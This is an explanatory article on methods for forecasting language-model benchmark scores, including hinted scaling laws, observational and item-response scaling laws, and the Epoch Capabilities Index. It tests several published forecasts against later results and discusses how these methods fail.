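On three of eight tasks that ask models to follow unusual patterns, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, pass rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues fitted these curves after the fact and did not claim to predict them. The method also fails on multiple-choice questions, because guessing soon produces a correct answer.

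Still, sampling more attempts per problem can fix some very bad forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with ten attempts per problem. The logistic curve they fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%. In another experiment, they gave the two small models 4,096 attempts per problem and measured scores of 0.175% and 0.665%. A logistic curve through those two scores predicts about 22% for the 32-billion-parameter model, so most of the original error seems to have come from giving the small models too few attempts.

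### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Another approach is to train the small models on the task itself until they can do some of it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, described each benchmark's scores with a flat line followed by a straight rise:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0),

where L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is the slope of the rise. E is the loss at which scores start to improve. Fine-tuning on examples of the task raised E, which means that weaker models could beat chance. More examples raised it further, according to

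E = k·(log D)^a + c,

where D is the number of examples and k, a and c come out of the fit. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, fitted both formulas together, and then set D to the handful of examples that appear in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which models should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLaMA series and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted E was within 0.1 of the true value. They measured how far ahead the method works by leaving out the later checkpoints. It could predict the turning point from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on the grammar test CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast missed, although the forecasts on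 either side of it succeeded.

In the same paper, Snell and colleagues forecast when models like LLaMA 2 would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.16%. They predicted this would happen at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss could mean a factor of two or more in model size. Nobody trained the larger models needed to check the forecast.

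The fine-tuning method predicts where scores start to rise, but not how high they will go. It also needs training examples. MMLU has no training set, so the researchers trained on its test questions and measured performance on the validation set. They suspect fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Giving the model part of the solution

Hinted scaling laws, which van Adrichem and colleagues introduced in November 2026, make each problem easier by a controlled amount. The hint level H measures how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

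- **Truncation** puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- **Masking** shows a solution with randomly chosen words hidden. At H = 0.3, it leaves 30% of the words visible.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token of the answer.

For truncation and masking, the solution must not reveal the final answer. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the researchers had a language model rewrite each solution to stop just before the answer. They searched the 2,360 rewritten solutions and found six that still stated the answer.

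Logit mixing works on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. The combined logit for each token is

z_model + H·z_teacher.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the model's logit for the right one is 2 below its logit for the wrong one. The right token then has a 12% chance. If the teacher's logit is 4 higher for the right token than for the wrong one, that chance rises to 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. At very high H, the teacher determines the whole answer, so every model gets the same score.

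The researchers then fit one formula to all the models and hint levels together:

score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)),

where C is the logarithm of compute or of model size. The score stays at the floor F until the logistic curve rises above it, and A is the ceiling. B is the lower end of the logistic curve. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they put its C into the formula and set H to 0.

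In the made-up example below, F and B are 0, A is 1, and the input to σ is 2C + 8H − 10, where C is the number of tenfold increases over the smallest model.

| Compute | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

On most benchmarks, the scores at H = 0 would look like zeros. But the last column rises by 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, and moving from H = 0.5 to H = 1 adds 4 logits. If moving from 0 to 0.5 also adds 4, the largest model's unhinted ability is −6 logits. Another thousandfold increase in compute would add 6 logits at the same rate, bringing the total to 0, so the forecast unhinted score is 50%.

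This forecast depends heavily on the assumption that a given amount of help adds the same number of logits everywhere. If the first half of the hint added only 2 logits, the largest model would start at −4 and the correct forecast would be 88%.

Measured scores support the assumption better for logit mixing than for the other hints. The formula fitted the logit-mixing scores with an average error of 1.7 points, no worse than separate curves for each model and each hint level. The error was 3.1 points for masking, compared with 1.8 for separate curves, and 3.3 points for truncation, compared with 1.6.

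The hints also have to reveal differences between models that all score zero. If the grader gives away the right answer with probability H, a model with an ordinary score of s gets H + (1 − H)·s, so all the zero-scoring models still tie. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that hints whose effect depends only on the ordinary score, as here, cannot improve on the best forecast from ordinary scores alone.

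### Forecasting Delphi's mathematics score

Their most detailed test used Delphi, Marin's series of models, at 12 levels of training compute from 3·10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10^22 FLOP got between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems right. The largest model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9%.

Delphi's small models couldn't make much use of written hints. Below 10^22 FLOP, none scored above 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer. For extrapolations beyond tenfold, forecasts were much too low with masking and much too high with truncation. Averaging the two worked well here, but their errors may not cancel on another benchmark.

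Logit mixing did better, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that had the reference solution in its prompt, as the teacher. A law fitted to models of at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, predicted a score within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary logistic curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP to the fit only reduced that error to 12 points.

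The same paper has a diagram in which the ordinary curve overshoots. This doesn't contradict those figures, because that curve is fitted to only the three smallest models, which used at most 1/5,600 of the target's compute. With so few scores, all near zero, small random differences largely determine the slope, so the forecast can miss in either direction.

Across nine fits that used different numbers of small models, logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6 points. These results relied on three training runs with different random seeds at each level of compute below the largest. With only the original run at each level, the average error was 10.2 points, so hints don't remove the need to repeat small training runs. There was only one run at 10^23 FLOP, and another might have scored somewhat higher or lower than 25.9%.

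The researchers also tried a two-stage fit, which predicts the loss on GSM8K solutions and then predicts the score from that loss. When they fitted both stages to Delphi's smaller models, the fit predicted a score near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Marin's own forecasts avoid this problem by taking the relation between loss and score from other developers' stronger models, but a developer at the frontier would not have stronger models to use. In van Adrichem and colleagues' reconstruction, this approach gave a sensible score curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the score.

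### A median error of 4.3 points

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested families of models that had gone through post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches them to follow instructions and reason. With Delphi included, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In 17 of 19 fits, the average of the masking and truncation forecasts predicted the largest model's performance more accurately than the ordinary logistic curve did.

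The ordinary logistic curve is a weak baseline, though. On AIME with two small Qwen2.5 models, it missed by 88 points, while the hinted forecast missed by 3. A forecast that the score would stay near zero would have missed by about 12. The hinted forecast is clearly better than that too, but by a much smaller margin.

The main comparison also leaves out three combinations of model family and benchmark. One is Qwen3 on AIME, where even the smallest model scored 13%, which is high enough to fit an ordinary trend. The other two are Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE, where every model scored between 2.0% and 3.6% and the largest in each family did worse than a much smaller one.

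The paper excludes families that never leave zero on the grounds that their scores are trivial to predict, but this is true only for someone who already knows the outcome. A safety team would want to know whether the method predicts a new capability when the next model will still fail, and the two HLE cases are a good test of that. The appendix plots forecasts for all three excluded combinations but doesn't list their errors, so readers can learn little about false alarms from the 4.3-point figure.

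Hints require a correct solution to every problem, or a teacher that can produce one. For HLE, the researchers used 176 of the 2,500 questions, all of which GPT-5.5 had produced a correct solution to. The results therefore describe problems that an existing model could solve. Forecasting when models will first solve a harder problem requires a person to write the solution, which nobody can do for an open research question.

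The teacher for logit mixing must also use the same tokens as the models under test. For the post-trained families, the researchers used each family's second-largest model, with the solution in its prompt. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models then scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels, because the smaller models' logits were closer together and the teacher had more effect on the mixed output. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

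### Starting an agent partway through a task

Cheaper forecasts would help most with long agentic tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack simulation used by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so a thousand attempts would cost $3 million to $5 million. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there, but didn't test this.

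Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on software repair in *Before They Can Solve*. They used ten base models, which have had no post-training and usually can't operate the tools an agent needs. They took successful attempts by stronger agents and reran the task's tests after every change to the code. They called the first change that made the tests pass the decisive step. They then gave each base model everything before that step and let it try to finish the repair.

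When base models each had 16 tries per task, their success rates ranked them almost exactly as their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was 0.99 with attempts from that benchmark and 0.95 with attempts from DeepSWE, another benchmark. Scores on HumanEval, which tests short programs, had a correlation of −0.39. With 32 tries on SWE-bench Verified, the correlation fell to 0.91 because the best models were approaching the maximum score, which can hide differences between models just as scores near zero do.

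Different companies post-trained the ten models in different ways, which could have affected the ranking. Yu and colleagues therefore gave three of the base models identical further training, and the order stayed the same. With only three models, though, a random ranking would match one time in six.

These results are good evidence that help can reveal differences among models that fail the whole task. They don't establish that help substitutes for scale, because the researchers ranked existing models and never forecast a larger model's score. The models also attempt the decisive step after another agent has investigated the fault and often written part of the repair, so a model could be good at finishing such work but unable to reach that point alone.

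Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time when the previous steps are another agent's correct work. If it starts after step 15, it succeeds 33% of the time, and extrapolating to the full task gives 1.2%. But if its accuracy falls to 70% when it builds on its own work, its true success rate on the full task is 0.08%, about 14 times lower. Researchers fitting a hinted law for agents would need to measure this drop, for example by also starting models from their own partly finished attempts.

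## Can a few shared abilities be extrapolated instead of single scores?

A model that fails every task on one benchmark usually has informative scores on others. If a few shared abilities determine most scores, a forecaster can estimate those abilities from benchmarks tested on many models, extrapolate their trend, and use the result to predict a score on the benchmark of interest.

### From a table of scores to a curve

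Ruan and colleagues did this with public models, without training any of their own, and called the resulting fits observational scaling laws. They began with the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

Principal component analysis reduces each model's row of scores, B, to a few ability numbers:

S = γB,

where γ holds the weight of each benchmark in each component. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

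Next, a straight line relates ability to training compute within each model family f:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f.

Finally, a logistic curve that all families share converts ability into a score on the target benchmark:

score = h·σ(β·S + α),

where β weights the components and h, the ceiling, came out at 1 in most fits.

The made-up example below has one ability and a target score of σ(2S − 6). Family B reaches any given ability with a tenth of the compute family A needs.

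| Compute | Ability, family A | Score, family A | Ability, family B | Score, family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8% | 2 | 12% |
| 100 | 2 | 12% | 3 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 88% |

No single curve fits both families when scores are plotted against compute, because at 100 units one family scores 12% and the other 50%. All eight points lie on the same curve when the scores are plotted against ability instead. A forecaster can therefore fit the curve with dozens of models from different developers, rather than the few in one family.

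Three components that explain 97% of the variation still leave noticeable errors. If scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the unexplained 3% amounts to a typical error of 20·√0.03, or about 3.5 points, which is often larger than the gap between leading models.

### Tests on emergent tasks and agents

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4·10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train Llama 2 7B, and tested them on the other 30. The targets included four BIG-Bench tasks on which scores are known to jump: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. On the arithmetic tasks, the usual cutoff left so many near-perfect models in the fit that forecasting was trivial. They therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K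 from the ability table.

The ability curves predicted the rise on these tasks much more accurately than curves fitted to compute. The compute baseline is weak, however, because it pools model families that use compute with different efficiency. Stronger evidence comes from a later test on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers had registered their curves in May 2024, and the predictions were still accurate when they checked them in September.

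The agent tests used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that take many steps, and held out the top tenth of models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard). The forecasts were close even though the models used in the fit scored more than 10 points lower, but there were only three forecasts to check. HumanEval had a large weight in both fits, which suggests that programming ability mattered for these agents.

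In all these tests, the held-out models' abilities came from their own scores on the standard benchmarks, so GPT-4 had to be trained and run on those benchmarks before anyone could predict its score as an agent. The results are good evidence that cheap benchmarks can predict scores on an expensive one. They are weaker evidence about models nobody has trained yet, because those forecasts also depend on the line relating compute to ability, which is unknown for a new family until someone has tested a few of its models.

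### A dated forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using release dates and fitting only the best models to date. They compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Some predicted the score directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a shared ability, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people picking the better of two models' answers.

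They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, repeatedly fitting them to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for the best models, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
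| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The first component did best in the tests, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their actual forecast because nearly all frontier models had an Elo rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the test errors are a poor guide to how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

In February 2025, they published two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. One was for a simple agent with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, which they had run with 17 models. The other was for the best published agents, many of them tailored to the benchmark. At the time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple agent scored about 33% and the best published agent scored 62.2%.

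| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple agents, start of 2026 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best agents reach 90% | Around March 2026 | By April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The forecast for the best agents was good. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*), and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still listed that as the best result in late February. The forecast was 6 points too high, whereas assuming no progress beyond 62.2% would have been 19 points too low. The forecast date for reaching 90% was also close. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April, scored 93.9%.

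The forecast for simple agents was 23 points too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists results for ten leading models, all using the same basic agent. Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and the tenth model scored 70%. SWE-bench describes this agent as a loop with no special structure, so it was no more elaborate than the one in the forecast.

Most of the ten models ran with high reasoning effort, which uses more compute per answer. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too conservative because it left out gains from this extra compute. Other test settings also affect scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores on Epoch's own version of the test rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the agent, the software environments and the token limits.

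Both forecasts used the same predicted Elo ratings, so an error in those ratings would have pushed both in the same direction. One forecast was too high and the other too low, so at least one of the two relations between Elo and score must have changed. The predicted gap between the best agents and simple ones was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 4. Developers had probably trained newer models to do much of what the elaborate agents used to do for them.

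Flaws in the benchmark make the later results harder to judge. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of those 82 can still be passed. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 with a simple agent, which leaves 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of them. If all 82 were impossible, no agent could score above about 84%, and the 87% forecast could not have come true.

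Models may have passed some of those tasks from memory. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. The accurate 90% date is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the 6-point error at the start of the year.

### Turning ability back into answers

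The logistic curve in an observational scaling law describes a whole benchmark at once. Item response scaling laws build that curve from individual items. Truong and colleagues fit

θ = a·log C + b

to each series of models, then calculate

score = (1/N)·Σ σ(d_j·(θ − z_j)),

where z_j is the difficulty of item j and d_j is its sharpness in the two-parameter model.

Suppose ability rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in compute and every d_j is 1. An easy benchmark has all its items at difficulty 1, while a hard one has half its items at 3 and half at 5.

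| Ability θ | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |

A forecaster could measure the first three abilities on the easy benchmark alone, extend the line to 4, and predict a score of 50% on the hard one. This works only if the difficulty estimates are right. If the hard items are one unit harder than estimated, the score at ability 4 will be 31%.

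Truong and colleagues tested the method on checkpoints of the *DataDecide* models. They estimated the item parameters from models trained on five of the 25 datasets. For models trained on the other 20, they used only 50 items per benchmark, or 500 in total, choosing each item to be the most informative given the current ability estimate. They then extrapolated from smaller models to predict which datasets would produce the most accurate billion-parameter models.

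The best version used the probability of the correct answer instead of 0-or-1 marks. It chose datasets about as well as an ordinary two-stage fit to the same probabilities on ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, and was more reliable on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. It produced no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

The researchers blame those three failures on items that are too alike. The standard deviation of item difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But similar difficulty alone should not prevent measurement, because the narrow benchmark described earlier measures ability more precisely than the wide one when its items match the models' abilities. A more likely cause seems to be items that barely separate strong models from weak ones, or that are much too easy or too hard for the models.

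Probabilities also help estimate the item parameters. In a simulation with 100 items, probabilities from two models were enough to recover the item difficulties almost perfectly, whereas 0-or-1 marks required at least 64 models. The simulated data followed the assumed formula with very little noise, so real benchmarks will probably need more than two models.

To test transfer, Truong and colleagues measured each checkpoint's ability on the easier half of a benchmark and used it to predict the scaling curve on the harder half. They also predicted curves on ARC Challenge from abilities measured on ARC Easy. Errors were generally low in both cases. In their smaller study of repeated attempts, abilities measured on the 2024 AIME problems also predicted results on the 2025 problems.

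These tests show that one ability scale can work for two related sets of items, but they don't establish that the scale extends to much stronger models. The largest model had only 1 billion parameters, and other models of the same sizes had already answered the hard items. An item that no model has solved has no reliable difficulty estimate, which limits the method for the items forecasters would most like to predict.

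### Model size and measurement error

Methods that extract abilities from benchmark scores may be extracting something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, examines this problem in two established methods.

Latent factor models, which psychologists developed for human tests, treat each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error specific to the test. They don't account for the size of the AI model, so the strongest factor they find may just reflect size. Principal component analysis has the same weakness and lacks an error term, so if a benchmark's instructions confuse certain models, it treats the resulting errors as differences in ability.

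The thesis combines factor models with scaling laws:

abilities = w·log n + residual
transformed scores = L·abilities + error,

where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each ability, and L is the weight of each ability in each score. The transformation allows for guessing and straightens the logistic curve.

The data were scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. However, a version with transformed scores and no size term gave nearly the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. Transforming the scores therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, with the size term contributing little.

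The thesis also compared how well the abilities predict a new task. It left out one subtask at a time, estimated every model's abilities from the other 18, and fitted the relation between those abilities and the omitted subtask on the lowest 80% of scores. The table gives the mean squared errors on the top 20%, in transformed units.

| Predictor | Average over 19 subtasks | Without Temporal sequences |
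|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The combined model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, Temporal sequences. The combined model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a result at least that good would happen by chance 18% of the time. Both methods outperformed model size by a much larger margin. Shared abilities clearly carry useful information about a new task, but these results don't show how best to extract those abilities.

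### New tasks, new models and saturated components

Shared abilities can predict performance on a new task only to the extent that existing benchmarks measure what the task requires. Even within BIG-Bench Hard, the combined model's squared errors on the Temporal sequences and Web of lies subtasks were about 11 and 9 times the median. Temporal sequences depends heavily on a factor that appears mostly in the largest models. An ability that weak models lack hardly varies among them, so a forecaster who fits only weak models has little chance of finding it.

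A fit can fail when the population of models changes, even if the task stays the same. Suppose a target depends equally on knowledge and reasoning, and both have always risen together. Forecasts based on knowledge, reasoning, or both would fit the past scores equally well. If the next models gain two units of reasoning and no knowledge, a model that started at 50% will reach 73%. The forecast based only on knowledge would stay at 50%, while the one based only on reasoning would give 88%.

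The shift to reasoning models was one such change, and the forecast for simple agents did not account for it. Public leaderboards also include many near-copies of popular models, which can give one developer's training recipe too much weight. Ilić and Gignac cut an earlier leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason. The Oxford thesis kept all 4,395 models with complete results.

Principal components are weighted sums of benchmark scores, so they saturate when the benchmarks do. Ruan and colleagues' first component could compare models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute because easy tests such as HellaSwag separated the small models and harder ones such as MMLU separated the large ones. Once a model does well on all of them, the component has little room to rise. A two-unit gain in ability might raise scores on the component benchmarks from 95% to 99% but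 raise the score on a harder target from 27% to 73%. A forecaster would see almost no gain in the shared ability and miss most of the rise in the target score.

Elo ratings have no such ceiling, but their meaning depends on which other models are in the pool, so a rating of 1,500 next year may not mean what it means today. Adding harder benchmarks to the table restores its range but changes the weights and units of every component, which starts a new series, as revising an exam does.

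## Can benchmarks of different difficulty be joined into one scale?

A scale can keep its units when harder benchmarks are added if each benchmark has its own estimated difficulty and enough models have scores on both the old and new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. Epoch AI continuously updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

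### From scores to capabilities

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)),

where C is capability, D is difficulty and α is slope, as before. This is the two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of each item, because many developers publish only total scores. One drawback, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results.

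A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores plus a small penalty on large values. The equation doesn't include dates or compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

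For the index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals roughly 24 or 29 index points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130. Because the index's zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than a model that scores 130.

### Models that took both benchmarks

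If older models had taken only old benchmarks and newer models only new ones, the scores couldn't show whether the newer models were better. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty in the newer group would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The software would still return estimates, but the penalty on large values would determine how the two groups compared.

If only one model took both sets of benchmarks, its scores fix the distance between the two groups but not their relative units. The newer group's values could still be spread further around the shared model, with smaller slopes to compensate. Fixing both the distance and the units requires at least two shared models of different capability, and many more in practice because scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark scores, which left more overlap among the rest.

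Suppose two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, are linked by a model that scores 95% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. The model's capability is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 logits above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.39 logits below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are about 4.3 logits apart. If the model had scored 97% on the easy benchmark, the gap would be about 4.9 logits.

In the made-up example below, ability rises by one logit from each of the five models to the next, and only the third model took both benchmarks. The easy benchmark's difficulty is 0.

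| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability, if model 3's easy score is 95% | Capability, if it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 88% | – | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 95% or 97% | 20% | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | – | 40% | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 5 | – | 65% | 4.9 | 5.5 |

A two-point error in a score of 95% on one old benchmark moves every later model by half a logit, while the same error at 50% would move them by only 0.08 logits. An error of this size is ordinary at 95% on a benchmark of 100 items. The differences among the later models stay the same, so the error shows up at the join between the benchmarks, where it makes steady progress look like a sudden jump.

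In real data, a model that links two benchmarks can have scores closer to the middle of the range. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. If the two benchmarks have equal slopes, these scores put them 2.7 logits apart, and misreading the 78% as 80% would change that gap by only 0.12 logits.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal slopes. If the hard benchmark in the made-up example had a slope of 2, a score of 20% would put model 3 only 0.7 below the benchmark's difficulty, and the gap would shrink from 4.3 to 3.6. Later gains on the hard benchmark would also count for half as much. The index estimates the slopes instead of assuming they are equal, but this requires a good spread of models on each benchmark.

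Testing more models on both benchmarks reduces random error in the estimated difficulty gap, but not errors the models share. If 3% of the easy benchmark's items had wrong answer keys, a model scoring 95% would have answered about 98% of the sound items correctly, and the true gap would be about 5.2. The estimates from all models near the ceiling would be too low, so averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

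The fitting method limits the influence of scores near the ceiling. Because it minimises errors in the scores themselves, a score of 95% has only about a twenty-eighth as much influence on a capability estimate as a score of 50% on a benchmark with the same slope. Where some models have mid-range scores on both benchmarks, those models largely determine how the benchmarks are linked. High scores also give less precise capability estimates. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would place an AI model at 161.6 index points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

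Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The estimates should improve when stronger models score in the middle of the range, but revising them also changes the positions of models already on the scale.

### Detecting an acceleration

Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

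Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose at a constant rate and then at a faster constant rate, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They generated benchmark scores for these models and estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. Then they fitted two connected straight lines to the estimates for the best models, with the date of the break also estimated from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

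The method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If one period in five contained an acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it with other evidence, to flag periods to examine more closely.

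Each simulated model also had a single true capability, so the test measured the effect of noise and not what happens when one number describes models badly.

On real data, the method found the April 2024 break described earlier. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues used as their threshold. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from roughly 8 to 15 index points a year and advises caution about estimates from before 2023. Since those years determine much of the earlier slope, the size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction.

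A forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard test. The small error is encouraging, although the forecast would have missed the change in the rate of progress.

### The Bayesian revision

The original paper's error bars show how far a model's capability can move before the total fitting error rises by 5%. That cutoff doesn't correspond to any particular probability. In November 2026, Barry and Emilia Álvarez introduced a version of the index that estimates a probability distribution over the unknown values instead of a single best set (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

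This makes it possible to calculate the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Two separate error ranges aren't enough to calculate these chances, because some errors affect both models' estimates. For example, if the link to the older benchmarks is off by half a logit, the estimates for two recent models tested on the same benchmarks shift together, and the difference between them barely changes.

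The revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so it neither created nor removed the general upward trend.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports at least one weak point in the new version, which is how it handles perfect scores. On a logistic curve, a perfect score would require infinite capability, so clipping replaces it with a slightly lower one. The choice of replacement can matter a great deal, because a score of 99% places a model 4.6 logits above a benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% places it 6.9 logits above.

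### A record of 174

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues report as a record, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress.

The score also roughly tests the original paper's forecast. Extending the paper's trend of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 (August 2025) gives about 167 to 170 for November 2026, which is 4 to 7 points too low. One record-setting model is not enough to establish another acceleration, and Bogaart and colleagues also treat it as a single data point.

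Scores on the index can change after a model's release because Epoch AI refits all the values together whenever new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra's score as 166, 3 points below the later figure. A forecaster should therefore take every point in a trend from the same version of the index. Copying each model's score from its launch announcement would mix versions.

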